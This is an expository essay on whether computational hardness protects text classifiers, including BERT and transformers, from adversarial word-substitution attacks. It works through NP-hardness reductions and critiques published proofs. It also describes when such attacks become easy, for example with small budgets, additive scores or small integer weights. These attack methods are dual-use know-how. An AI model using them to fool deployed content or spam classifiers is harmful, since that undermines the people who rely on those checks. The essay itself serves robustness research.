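# Computational hardness of adversarial text attacks, and whether it protects text classifiers

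## Word substitutions, shuffled text and what a hardness proof claims

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, or favourable and unfavourable film reviews. An adversarial attack on a classifier is a small, deliberate change to a text that keeps its meaning for a human reader but makes the program choose the wrong category. Finding such a change is a search problem, so its difficulty can be studied with computational complexity theory, which ranks problems by how long their best algorithms take. Theorists have proved that this search is hard in a precise sense, and that putting the sentences of a shuffled document back in order is hard in the same sense. These proofs establish less than the word "hard" suggests, which limits how much protection a defender can infer from them. A defender might hope that a classifier is safe in practice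 because nobody can find a fooling text quickly, even though such texts exist.

### The two problems

A word-substitution attack replaces some words in a text with allowed alternatives, usually near-synonyms, until the classifier changes its label. In an invented example, a classifier scores film reviews from 0 to 1 and labels those above 0.5 "favourable". It gives the review "A charming film with a clever script and a slow middle" a score of 0.83. The attacker changes "clever" to "crafty", which lowers the score to 0.61, then changes "charming" to "quaint", which lowers it to 0.44 and flips the label.

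*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) defines a classifier as a function F that assigns a label to every text X and produces a score F_y(X) for each possible label y. Each position the attacker may change has a substitution set, which contains the original word and its allowed replacements. The attacker may also have a budget r, the maximum number of words the attack may change. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses nearly the same definition and fills the substitution sets automatically with words whose numerical representations are close together. In its experiments, an existing attack cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, from 91% to 20.1% on IMDB film reviews. The search problem takes the substitution sets as given, whether or not words such as "crafty" and "clever" are really synonyms.

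The number of candidate texts is the product of the set sizes. Twenty positions with five words each give 5²⁰ candidates, about 95 trillion. If the attacker's budget allows at most two of the twenty words to change, 3,121 candidates remain, including the original.

These four shuffled sentences illustrate the ordering problem: "The vicar carried the hymn books up to the gallery. By Monday evening it had reached the church steps. It had rained for three days. On Sunday the river came over its bank." Most readers will put the rain first, then the river, the church steps and finally the vicar. Four sentences have only 24 possible orders, but twenty sentences have 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20), or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

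To restore the order of shuffled sentences, an algorithm needs a way to score each possible order. *Word Ordering Without Syntax* (Schmaltz, Rush and Shieber, 2016) addresses a smaller, related problem, reordering the shuffled words of a single sentence, and defines the task as finding the order that scores highest under a function learned from text. For sentences in a document, a simple scoring function gives each pair of neighbouring sentences an adjacency score, which measures how well the second follows the first, and adds these scores up. The original order may not score highest, because the writer may have chosen an unusual opening. A program can therefore go wrong because its scores are poor or because its search misses the highest-scoring order, and the hardness proofs concern only the search.

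### Why a huge search space is not yet hardness

Having 95 trillion candidates does not by itself make the problem hard. Sorting is a simple counterexample, given in *INFO 150*, a set of university lecture notes (Barrington, 2017). A list of n items has n! possible orders, and a sorting program has to find the right one, yet the standard methods need only about n log n steps. Twenty items have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, the same number as the twenty shuffled sentences, but sorting them takes fewer than a hundred comparisons. Each comparison can rule out about half of the remaining orders, so the program never has to check them one by one.

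*The Status of the P Versus NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2009) describes an easy problem and a hard one that look almost alike. A teacher wants to pair up forty students so that all partners get on, and there are more than 300 billion trillion ways to pair them. Jack Edmonds published an efficient algorithm for this in 1965. If the teacher wants groups of three instead, nobody knows an efficient algorithm, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Lecture notes from the Santa Fe Institute give a similar example about routes through a network. It is easy to find a route that uses every link exactly once, but finding one that visits every node exactly once seems to need exponential time. Shuffling text is more like the second problem, because each ordering includes every sentence exactly once.

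A directed search can find adversarial texts even when they are rare, so their rarity is also weak evidence that a classifier is safe. In experiments that Yang and colleagues finished in 2021, attacks on BERT succeeded on more than 89% of IMDB reviews and changed 4.5 words on average. Yet for more than 90% of the texts, a random choice of allowed words left the prediction correct with a probability above 0.9. In *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, Li and Yang (2022) reported that attacks usually needed hundreds or thousands of queries to the classifier per adversarial text, which cost roughly $0.50 to $1 on a commercial cloud service, and they aimed to reduce that number. These models and prices are old, but they show that the number of possible texts can be many orders of magnitude larger than the number a search has to try.

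### P, NP and their relatives

Complexity theorists judge an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the input's length n, not by how many candidates there are. They call the algorithm efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is too fast to qualify. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some efficient algorithm answers correctly for every input.

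NP is the class of problems in which a "yes" answer comes with evidence that anyone can check efficiently. One example is deciding whether an attacker can flip a review's label by changing at most r words, provided that the classifier runs efficiently. The evidence is the altered review, which one checks by comparing its words with the substitution sets, counting the changes and running the classifier once. Every problem in P is also in NP, so membership in NP doesn't show that a problem is hard. Most theorists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

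The evidence for difficulty comes from reductions. A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the yes-or-no answer. If problem A translates into problem B, a fast algorithm for B would give a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. To prove a new problem hard, one therefore translates a known hard problem into it, not the other way round. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm solves all instances of an NP-hard problem. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) proves that word substitution is NP-hard by translating into it the problem of picking numbers from a list that add up exactly to a target.

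Several tasks related to the substitution problem sound alike but belong to different complexity classes. Yang and colleagues classify them as follows when neither the task nor the network is restricted.

| Task | In terms of the film review | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fooling text | Does some allowed rewriting flip the label? | in NP |
| Finding the smallest change | How few replaced words are enough to flip it? | NP-hard |
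| Certification | Does every allowed rewriting keep the label? | in coNP |
| Counting | How many allowed rewritings flip it? | #P-hard |

The class coNP is like NP, except that the "no" answers are the ones with evidence that is quick to check. One fooling text proves that a review is not safe, but there may be no general method of confirming that it is safe that is much better than checking every candidate. The class #P contains the problems of counting solutions, which is at least as hard as telling whether there are any. The smallest change that flips the label also determines the maximum safe radius, the largest budget at which no allowed substitution changes the label. If flipping the review takes at least four replaced words, its maximum safe radius is three.

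Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved matching results for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, with numerical inputs such as images. For these networks, deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete and proving that none exists is coNP-complete, so the hardness affects defenders as well as attackers.

### What an NP-hardness proof leaves open

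In all these definitions, running time means the time on the worst input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines it as the maximum over all inputs of size n. An algorithm that finishes at once on every review but one in a trillion, and takes exponential time on that one, therefore counts as exponential. An NP-hardness proof rules out an algorithm that is fast on every instance, but not one that is fast on nearly all of them.

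A reduction constructs whatever instances its translation needs, so they may not resemble those found in practice. Marro and Lombardi say they choose the networks in their proofs without regard to how likely such networks are to arise naturally. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares NP-complete problems to a jigsaw, where checking a finished puzzle is always easy but finding the arrangement may be easy or hard depending on the pattern on the pieces. Instances of the same size can therefore differ greatly in difficulty. The best-studied NP-complete problem is satisfiability, which involves choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula comes out true. It was the first to be proved NP-complete, yet Fortnow reported in 2009 that the programs in solver competitions could often settle formulas with a million variables.

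Average-case hardness is the stronger property that would exclude this. It belongs to a problem together with a stated distribution, which is a rule for drawing instances at random. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) defines it for yes-or-no problems as, roughly, the condition that no efficient algorithm answers random instances much more reliably than a coin toss. For search problems, where guessing almost never succeeds, the corresponding condition is that no efficient algorithm solves a noticeable share of the instances.

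Nobody knows whether worst-case hardness implies any average-case hardness. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) lists as a major open question whether P ≠ NP implies that NP contains a problem that is hard on average. *Algorithmic Applications of Hypergraph and Partition Containers* (2022) repeats the point and adds that many central NP-complete problems become easier when their instances are somewhat regular. Work on the question continues, for instance in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026).

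Worst-case analysis still has some merit. Average-case results depend on the distribution of inputs, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of film reviews. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* mention the common observation that worst-case complexity is often the more reliable guide to difficulty unless one makes fairly specific assumptions. Marro and Lombardi add that worst-case gaps between problems tend to show up in practice too. That may be right, but the gap they have in mind favours the attacker, because in their setting, training a network to resist attacks belongs to a class that theorists believe to be harder than NP.

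NP-hardness also concerns how running time grows with input length, and it doesn't determine the running time at any particular length. Richard Bellman's 1962 method for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through n cities) takes about 2ⁿ × n² steps, where the naive method tries up to n! tours. The same method can find the best order for n sentences when each adjacent pair has a score, because this is the same problem without the return to the starting city. At a billion steps per second, twenty sentences take about half a second, forty take about three weeks, and sixty take more than 100,000 years. NP-hardness therefore has no practical consequence for a twenty-sentence document. Exponential growth can even be harmless at every input length that matters. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia is a running time of 2 to the power 0.000001n, which only doubles with every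 million units of input.

Finally, the proofs concern exact answers. Marro and Lombardi call an attack exact if it finds the smallest possible change or, in the yes-or-no version, succeeds whenever a solution exists. They call all other attacks heuristic. When they ran a pool of seven heuristic attacks on small image classifiers, the changes it found were on average only 2% to 5% larger than the true minimum. Fortnow notes that for some problems, such as finding the largest group of people who all get on with each other, no efficient algorithm can find even a rough approximation unless P = NP. But an attacker seldom needs the minimum. If the search replaces six words when four would have been enough, the review still gets the wrong label, although a strict budget might rule out the extra changes or a suspicious reader might notice them.

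An attacker can also abandon a difficult text and try another. Someone who fails on nine reviews but fools the classifier on the tenth has a fooling text, whereas a defender who promises to certify every review must handle the hardest ones. To protect a classifier, hardness would have to apply to ordinary texts of ordinary length, and to finding the imperfect attacks that would satisfy an attacker. Cryptographers have a similar requirement and rely on stronger assumptions about average cases because, as Fortnow notes, P ≠ NP is not enough for public-key encryption. For the two text problems, the question is when, if ever, a proof of NP-hardness helps the defender.

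## Why finding a fooling substitution is NP-hard

To prove that the attacker's search is NP-hard, one encodes a known NP-hard problem as a text, a list of allowed words and a classifier. Whoever writes the proof chooses the classifier, and that choice determines how strong the result is and how closely the classifier resembles one that people would use.

### Ceilings and floors

Yang and colleagues give lower bounds on the difficulty of two of the four tasks and upper bounds for the other two. They offer no proofs of their own, and cite earlier work on neural networks for certification and counting. They label finding the smallest change "NP-hard" and counting "#P-hard", which means that each task is at least that difficult. Finding a fooling substitution is labeled "in NP" and certification "in coNP", which only limits how difficult they can be, and a task with such a label may still be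 trivial. For example, if a classifier gives every word a fixed weight and adds the weights up, attacking it is a problem in NP, yet the attacker only has to take the lowest-weighted word at each position. Showing that finding a fooling substitution is NP-hard therefore needs a separate argument.

The four tasks are also closely related. Suppose a program could tell, for any text and any budget r, whether changing at most r words flips the label. A text with twenty changeable positions has 21 possible results (a minimum of 1 to 20 changes, or no fooling text at all), so binary search finds the right one in at most five questions. The attacker can then use the same program to find a fooling text, one position at a time, by asking whether one still exists with a particular word in that position. With five possible words per position, this takes at most eighty more questions. A fast program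 for the yes-or-no question would therefore let the attacker do every task quickly except count the fooling texts.

An algorithm that decides whether a fooling text exists would also give the defender a certificate, because certification asks the same question with the answers reversed. Yang and colleagues remark that some papers therefore describe certification as being in NP too. The two tasks differ in the evidence they produce. Anyone can check a fooling text, but a report that none exists could be the result of a bug in the program.

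### A sum that has to come out exactly

Qi Lei, Lingfei Wu and colleagues gave a hardness proof for text in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*. In their formulation, the attacker chooses an index for each position, where 0 keeps the original word and any other number selects a replacement. The attacker tries to maximize the score of a chosen wrong label while replacing at most m words. Their proof starts from the exact-total problem, known as subset sum.

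A small invented case shows the idea. A review contains four words that the attacker may swap, each for a single alternative. The swaps add 3, 5, 8 and 9 to a total s, which starts at zero. The classifier computes

1/2 − ReLU(s − 13) − ReLU(13 − s)

and changes its label if the result is positive. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so the two ReLU terms together give the distance between s and 13. The score is positive only if the weights of the swapped words sum to exactly 13. Of the sixteen possible versions of the review, one succeeds, the version that swaps the words with weights 5 and 8.

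Greedy search fails here. It begins with the word of weight 9, which brings the total closest to 13, and then adds 3 or 5 to reach 12 or 14. Both totals score −1/2, and every further swap makes the score worse. This example shows only that one method fails. The general claim holds because anyone can write down the matching review and network for any list and any target, so a fast attack algorithm that never failed would also solve subset sum quickly.

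The weakness of this construction is that it requires very large numbers. For a target of 13, a program can go through the words one by one and keep a list of every total up to 13 that it can reach, which is never more than fourteen entries. In general, this method takes about n × W steps for n words and a target W, which is fast unless W is enormous. A difficult instance might have a hundred positions with weights of thirty digits each. Text classifiers usually store their weights in 16 or 32 bits, which hold about three or seven significant digits, so a network using ordinary arithmetic could not represent the difficult instances.

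### Checking the published proof

Lei and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that the attack problem is NP-hard for general classifiers and "even for some convex" ones. A convex function curves upwards like a bowl, and a concave one curves downwards like a dome.

The proof, in the appendix, uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents words. The embedding of the original word at position i has s_i as its first coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and the embedding of every replacement is all zeros. Swapping a word removes its number from the sum, whereas in the small example it adds it, but the argument works either way. The attacker looks for the combination of words whose embeddings sum as closely as possible to a target vector containing W. If the best sum matches the target exactly, the subset-sum instance has a solution. The proof omits the budget, which in effect allows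 the attacker to change every word.

This works only if the attacker minimises the distance to the target. The formula printed in the appendix maximises it, but the "max" is presumably a slip, because the next sentence refers to the best approximation and maximising would be easy here. With positive numbers, the total farthest from W is always the smallest or the largest possible one; in the small example, 0 is 13 away from the target and 25 is 12 away. With the slip corrected, the score that the attacker maximises is minus the squared distance, which peaks at the target and decreases with distance from it. That function is concave, so the proof doesn't support the word "convex" in the proposition. Perhaps Lei and colleagues meant "convex" in the looser sense, in which maximising a concave function counts as a convex problem.

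The proposition is still true as worded, and it can be proved using max-cut, another classic NP-hard problem. This repair is an illustration and isn't part of the paper. In max-cut, a host splits guests between two tables so that as many feuding pairs as possible sit apart. Each guest becomes a position in the text, with the original word standing for the left table and the replacement for the right. The embeddings have one coordinate for each feuding pair. In that coordinate, one guest of the pair contributes +1 at the left table and −1 at the right, and the other contributes the opposite. The contributions cancel if the pair shares a table and add up to +2 or −2 if it doesn't, so the squared length of the summed embeddings is four times the number of separated pairs. Maximising that squared length solves max-cut, and squared length is a convex function, so maximising a convex score is NP-hard.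 This score is the appendix's printed formula with a target of zero, and the construction needs no large numbers.

An anonymised version of *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* describes the attack problem as "polynomially reduced to subset sum", while the version with the authors' names describes it as reduced *from* subset sum. Only translating subset sum into the attack problem proves hardness, in line with the general rule in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026). Translating the attack problem into subset sum proves only that a subset-sum solver would be enough to carry out the attack. Even an easy problem like adding two numbers can be translated this way, since every problem in NP translates into subset sum. The appendix proof runs in the right direction, so the mistake in the anonymised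 version seems to be one of wording.

### Forbidden combinations of words

A construction based on 3-SAT gives a stronger result than the one based on subset sum and covers more of the four tasks. 3-SAT is a restricted form of satisfiability that is still NP-complete. Its formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause names three conditions, such as "a is true" or "b is false", and holds if at least one of them is met.

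Each variable in the formula becomes a position in the text with two allowed words, the original for "false" and a replacement for "true". The network has one hidden unit per clause, which computes ReLU(1 − t), where t is the number of the clause's conditions that hold. The unit outputs 1 if none hold and 0 otherwise. The network's score is 1/2 minus the sum of all the units' outputs, so it is positive exactly when the text satisfies every clause.

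In the film review, "charming" may become "quaint", "clever" may become "crafty" and "slow" may become "unhurried". The clause "quaint, or not crafty, or not unhurried" fails only when the review contains "crafty" and "unhurried" but still has "charming", so the unit for this clause subtracts a point from every version with that combination. In this translation, a 3-SAT formula is a list of forbidden combinations of three words, and a fooling text has to avoid them all. This is easy when there are few clauses, but when there are many overlapping ones, a swap that removes one forbidden combination tends to create another, and no known method is fast on every list.

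If the original text already satisfies the formula, the classifier errs without any attack. The translation can set such cases aside, because in those cases setting every variable to false solves the formula.

The network is an illustration rather than a published theorem about text, but the technique is standard. Katz and colleagues used 3-SAT to prove that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, in the 2017 paper that introduced the verification program Reluplex. Their networks take continuous inputs, so the proof needs extra units that force each input to one of two values. With text, the substitution sets already do this. Yang and colleagues cite the Reluplex paper when they place certification in coNP.

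The construction shows that finding a fooling substitution is NP-hard. Together with Yang and colleagues' result that the yes-or-no version is in NP, this makes that version NP-complete. Subset sum can be solved efficiently when its numbers are small, but this problem stays hard even when the network has one hidden layer and its weights are all 0, 1 or −1. Marro and Lombardi's NP-completeness result for attacks on ReLU networks with numerical inputs has the same form.

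The same network also makes certification hard, because proving that a text is safe amounts to proving that no values satisfy the formula, which is coNP-complete. If every safe text had a short, quickly checkable proof of safety, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most theorists doubt. A defender who wants to certify texts for arbitrary networks must therefore expect some safe texts to have only very long proofs.

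The construction also shows that counting fooling texts is hard, because each one matches exactly one way of satisfying the formula. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. If each clause has two conditions instead of the three in 3-SAT, a fast algorithm finds a solution whenever one exists, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the solutions is still #P-complete. Building the same kind of network with two conditions per unit gives the same result for fooling texts.

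Estimating the number of fooling versions to within some factor is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because any such estimate would distinguish zero from one. But one can estimate the share of versions that flip the label, which Yang and colleagues do by drawing 5,000 random versions of each text. By their bound, the estimate is within 2.5 percentage points of the true share with a probability of at least 99.5%. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of versions, so the method works as well for 95 trillion versions as for three thousand. However, it cannot distinguish a review with no fooling version from one with a million of them among 95 trillion.

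### The fewest changes

Finding the smallest change that fools a classifier can be hard even when fooling it takes no search. In the set-cover problem, each option meets some of a list of requirements, and the aim is to meet them all with as few options as possible. The network represents each option as a word swap and each requirement as a hidden unit that computes ReLU(1 − c), where c is the number of swapped words that meet the requirement. The score is again 1/2 minus the sum of the units. If each requirement is met by at least one word, an attacker who swaps every word always succeeds. But finding the smallest successful attack is exactly the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard.

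For set cover, theorists know almost exactly how good a fast approximation can be. If there are m requirements, always choosing the option that meets the most outstanding ones never takes more than about ln m times the minimum, where ln is the natural logarithm. Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved in 2014 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor noticeably below ln m unless P = NP. Through the translation, the barrier applies to attacks too. For a network with a thousand such units, ln m is about 6.9. Taken at face value, this means that where forty swaps would do, a fast algorithm can promise only to use no more than about 276. (The theorem concerns the trend as m grows, so the figure for a thousand units is only indicative.)

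Other networks have no such modest limit. Suppose we add 20,000 words, each with one alternative, to the text for a 3-SAT network whose formula has twenty variables. An extra layer switches off all the clause units if the attacker swaps all 20,000, so a fooling text always exists. If the formula has a solution, at most twenty swaps are enough. Otherwise, the attacker needs 20,000. An algorithm guaranteed to stay within 999 times the minimum would use at most 19,980 swaps whenever the formula has a solution, so the number of swaps it used would show whether a solution exists. With more added words, the same argument rules out any factor up to a fixed power of the text's length.

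The logarithmic barrier thus applies to classifiers for which another swap never hurts the attacker. In the 3-SAT network, a swap can undo the benefit of an earlier one, and even a very loose approximation guarantee is NP-hard to achieve. Neither limit matters much when only a few swaps are needed, because an attacker with a fixed budget of two or three words can try every combination in polynomial time.

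### An argument from a special case

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, argue for NP-hardness differently. They describe an attack as choosing a set of replacement words, at most one from each position's candidates, to maximise a function that measures how well the text fools the classifier. This is a special case, with every d_i equal to 1, of a more general problem that allows up to d_i items from group i, where each d_i can be any whole number. They cite a 1977 paper by Cornuejols, Fisher and Nemhauser for the NP-hardness of the general problem, and conclude that the attack is NP-hard too.

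The inference is invalid because a hard problem can have a special case that contains only easy instances. For example, attacking a classifier that adds up fixed word weights is also a special case of the general problem, with the same limits of 1, but the attacker can solve it by taking the best word in each group. The same argument would prove this easy task NP-hard. Liu and colleagues instead need to show that a hard problem is a special case of the attack.

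Their conclusion is still correct, because it follows from the 3-SAT network, and the problem in the 1977 paper can also be used to repair their argument. In that problem, a firm wants to open accounts at K banks so that its cheques take as long as possible to clear. It pays each creditor from whichever of its accounts clears most slowly for that creditor, and it wants the largest total delay. To turn this into a text attack, give the text K positions and include a word for every bank among the candidates at each position. (Liu and colleagues already treat the same word at two positions as two separate items.) For each creditor, the network has one feature whose value is the longest delay among the chosen words, and the score is the sum of the features. Choosing K banks is then the same as attacking a text with K changeable words, so the bank problem is a special case of the attack problem,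 as a hardness proof requires.

The paper also considers attackers who see only the classifier's label, not its scores. If exactly one of 95 trillion versions flips the label, each failed query rules out only one version. Any method then needs about 47 trillion queries on average, however powerful the attacker's computer is and whether or not P equals NP. NP-hardness, by contrast, concerns an attacker who has the complete network, including its weights, and still cannot compute the answer quickly.

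### Convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks

The networks in these constructions connect every word directly to every hidden unit. Text classifiers usually have more structure, but the common designs can all compute the same sums.

A word-level convolutional network computes features for each short stretch of text and keeps each feature's highest value across the whole text. This step, called max-pooling, is enough to encode set cover. Each requirement becomes a feature with the value 1 if some word in the text meets it, and the final layer checks whether the features sum to more than m − 1/2. The bank problem has the same form. Lei and colleagues prove that simplified networks of this kind are submodular when no replacement lowers any feature, and the set-cover network meets that condition. Finding the exact optimum is therefore still NP-hard for submodular networks, although submodularity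 does give greedy search a guarantee.

Recurrent networks read a text word by word and update an internal state after each word. If the state is a single number to which each word adds its weight, and the final layer computes that number's distance from 13, the result is the subset-sum classifier. If the state has one number per clause, the network can count satisfied conditions and reproduce the 3-SAT classifier. Lei and colleagues also have a submodularity theorem for recurrent networks with a one-number state, but in those networks the output is a multiple of the last state. In the subset-sum version, the output rises until the total reaches 13 and then falls, so it does not have diminishing returns.

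Transformers, such as BERT and current large language models, combine information from different positions by taking weighted averages. If all the weights are equal, multiplying the average by the number of words gives the sum, and the ReLU layer that follows can compute the clause units from it, so one transformer layer is enough in principle. This sketch leaves out the normalisation steps that rescale numbers between layers. BERT also replaces ReLU with a smooth function that approximates it closely when the layer's weights are large. Neither difference seems likely to make the worst case easy, but a full proof would have to deal with both.

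So the NP-hardness depends little on the architecture. It arises whenever a classifier can add up contributions from many words and react sharply to the totals. Attacks on nearly all competing designs are NP-hard in the worst case, so this hardness is not a special merit of any one of them.

### Fixed networks and growing texts

The constructions so far build a new network for every formula or list of numbers. A deployed classifier is a single network with fixed weights, and it usually has a maximum input length, which for BERT is 512 words or word pieces. The number of possible inputs is therefore very large but finite. NP-hardness concerns how the difficulty of a problem grows with the size of its input, so strictly speaking it does not apply to such a classifier. Attacking one fixed network can be NP-hard only if the texts can grow without limit.

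For a recurrent network, the difficulty of finding a fooling substitution depends on how much information the network's state can hold. If the state fits into a fixed number of bits, there are only finitely many states. An attacker can then work through the text and record the fewest changes that lead to each state, which takes time proportional to the length of the text.

At the other extreme, the classifier is fixed and can check formulas. The text lists a formula's clauses in words that the attacker may not change, followed by words that the attacker may set to "true" or "false". The classifier flips its label if these values satisfy the clauses. Attacking this one classifier is NP-hard because the formula is now part of the text. A language model instructed to check such formulas would be a rough example, although it would make mistakes on long ones.

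Substitution never changes a text's length, so a search through every candidate will finish. If the attacker can also insert any number of words, the search may never finish. In Post's correspondence problem, each type of domino has one string of letters on its upper half and another on its lower half. The problem is to decide, for a given set of types, whether some row of dominoes, with repeats allowed, spells the same string above and below. Emil Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every set.

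A recurrent network can keep track of such a row of dominoes. Each word stands for a domino, and two numbers in the network's state store the upper and lower strings as digits after the decimal point, newest letters first. If the network changes its label exactly when the two numbers are equal, then deciding whether any text fools it is Post's correspondence problem, which no program can solve in general, however long it runs. This argument only works if the numbers can have unlimited digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, the oldest letters would be lost, so two strings that shared only their most recent letters would count as equal.

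## Restrictions that make the substitution search easy

The hardness constructions rely on an attacker who may change many words and a classifier that can combine those words in any way. If either is limited, a fast algorithm can often find the best substitutions exactly, or at least come within a known margin of the best.

### A small, fixed budget

Yang and colleagues prove that certification belongs to P for any fixed budget r. Their algorithm tries everything. There are C(n, r) ways to choose r of a text's n words, and each chosen position then takes one of at most v words, so there are at most C(n, r) × vʳ texts to check. That number never exceeds (nv)ʳ, which is a polynomial in n as long as r stays the same. (Their v includes the original word, so the formula also covers texts with fewer than r changes.)

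The IMDB reviews in their experiments average 215 words, and they keep the five closest synonyms for each position. If every word in such a review had five alternatives, the number of texts with exactly r changes would be:

| Words changed | Texts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,075 |
| 2 | 575,125 |
| 3 | 204,169,375 |
| 4 | 54,104,884,375 |

Checking every text within the budget completes all four tasks at once, from finding a text that fools the classifier to counting all such texts. This method doesn't need the classifier's weights, and it works as well on the 3-SAT network as on any other.

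The argument works for any input with finitely many possible values per position, including the pixels of an ordinary digital image, although Yang and colleagues call the result specific to language because words are discrete. The difference is that image attacks usually change every pixel slightly, whereas text attacks replace a few words.

The theorem is less useful for larger budgets, since ten changes to the same review give about 4.6 × 10²³ texts. It also doesn't cover the budgets that many attacks set as a share of the text, because those grow with the text. In their attack experiments, for example, Yang and colleagues counted an adversarial text as valid if it changed less than 25% of the words, which allows 53 changes in a 215-word review.

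### Why the exponent probably has to stay

An algorithm whose running time has r in the exponent of n is polynomial for each fixed r, but it quickly becomes too slow to use as r grows. Parameterised complexity is the branch of complexity theory that studies when this can be avoided. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) gives the usual definition: a problem with parameter k is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in f(k) × nᶜ steps, where the exponent c doesn't depend on k. The natural parameter for the attacker is the budget r. An algorithm that took 2ʳ × n² steps would need 739,600 steps for four changes to a 215-word review, and allowing a fifth change would only double that number.

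A fixed-parameter algorithm for attacks with r swaps that worked on all classifiers would, through the set-cover network, also be one for set cover with r options. Rod Downey and Michael Fellows showed in the 1990s that set cover is complete for a class called W[2], which makes such an algorithm very unlikely. (*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* describes the related class W[1] as the counterpart of NP in this theory.) In 2010, Mihai Pătraşcu and Ryan Williams showed that for a special case of set cover with r of at least 3, even lowering the exponent from r to r − 0.01 would give a much faster algorithm for satisfiability than any known.

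These results concern networks whose hidden units may take input from any number of words. If each unit in the set-cover or 3-SAT network takes input from only three words, and each word has one alternative, the attacker can use a search whose maximum size doesn't depend on the length of the text. The attacker picks any unit that still blocks the attack. A successful text must differ from the current one in at least one of that unit's three words, so the attacker tries each of the three swaps and repeats the process with one fewer change left. For four changes, this search visits at most 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 texts, while enumeration would go through about 88 million. The attacker must be able to see the units to run this search.

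### Scores that add up over words

A perceptron is a classifier that, like many early spam filters, adds up fixed word weights and compares the total with a threshold. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for perceptrons with yes-or-no inputs, it is possible to decide in polynomial time whether at most k input changes can flip the output.

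For text, the attacker computes how much each alternative would raise the score of the wrong label, keeps the best gain at each position, sorts the positions by gain and changes the top r. Since the gains don't interact, exchanging a chosen position for a lower-ranked one can never help. For the 215-word review, the attacker computes 1,075 gains and sorts 215 of them. To find the smallest change that flips the label, the attacker makes the changes in sorted order until it flips.

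Counting is still hard: Barceló and colleagues prove that it is #P-complete even for perceptrons.

Neural networks don't add up word scores like this, but an attacker can approximate them with a function that does. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, by Lei and colleagues, replaces the network with its first-order approximation, which assumes that the score's gradient at the original text stays the same however far the words move. The predicted score is then a sum over positions, and Proposition 2 of the paper states that the best attack on this approximation can be found in polynomial time. The proof weights each position by the score of its best word without subtracting the score of the original word, so a position where the score can rise from 5 to 6 would outrank one where it can rise from 0 to 3. The proposition holds once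 the subtraction is included.

The method solves the approximation exactly, but its solution may not be the best one for the real classifier. In the small subset-sum example, where the swaps add 3, 5, 8 and 9 and the target is 13, the original text scores −12.5, and the score initially rises by one for each unit added to the total. The approximation assumes that this rise continues, so it recommends all four swaps and predicts a score of 12.5. But the swaps bring the total to 25, which overshoots the target, and the true score is −11.5. Real networks cause milder errors of the same kind. Lei and colleagues point out that ReLU units have sharp bends and that the embeddings of synonyms may lie far apart. On Yelp reviews, an attack that relied on the gradient alone fooled their convolutional network 9.1% of the time, compared with 45.0% for ordinary greedy search.

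Even a perceptron becomes hard to attack if a second sum restricts which texts the attacker may use. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that finding a small change that flips a perceptron is NP-hard when a second perceptron decides which inputs are allowed. This can happen with the subset-sum numbers if the classifier flips when the swapped weights total at least 13, and a plausibility rule rejects texts whose weights total more than 13. The attacker then has to find swaps that total exactly 13. Text attacks usually include such rules. Lei and colleagues, for example, limit how much a replacement may change the probability that a language model assigns to the text. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* also reports that plausibility constraints seem to make the search hard.

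### Small whole numbers

Listing the reachable totals, which solves subset sum when the numbers are small, also works when there is more than one target total. Suppose a classifier's score depends on the text only through a single total, and each swap changes that total by a whole number between −127 and 127, about the range of an 8-bit number. In a 215-word review, swaps can change the total by at most 27,305 in either direction, which gives at most 54,611 possible values. As with a recurrent network that has finitely many states, the attacker makes a table of the fewest swaps needed to reach each value. With five alternatives per word, this takes about 70 million steps. The attacker then computes the score for every reachable total, so the method works even if the score rises and falls irregularly as the total changes. If the table instead records the number of ways to reach each total,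 the attacker can use it to count the texts that fool a perceptron.

A problem is weakly NP-hard if it is NP-hard but has an algorithm like this, whose running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers rather than in how many digits they have. A problem is strongly NP-hard if it stays NP-hard even when no number in the input exceeds some fixed power of the input's length. No table of this kind can solve such a problem quickly unless P = NP. The subset-sum reduction of Lei and colleagues shows only weak hardness, whereas the 3-SAT and max-cut constructions show strong hardness.

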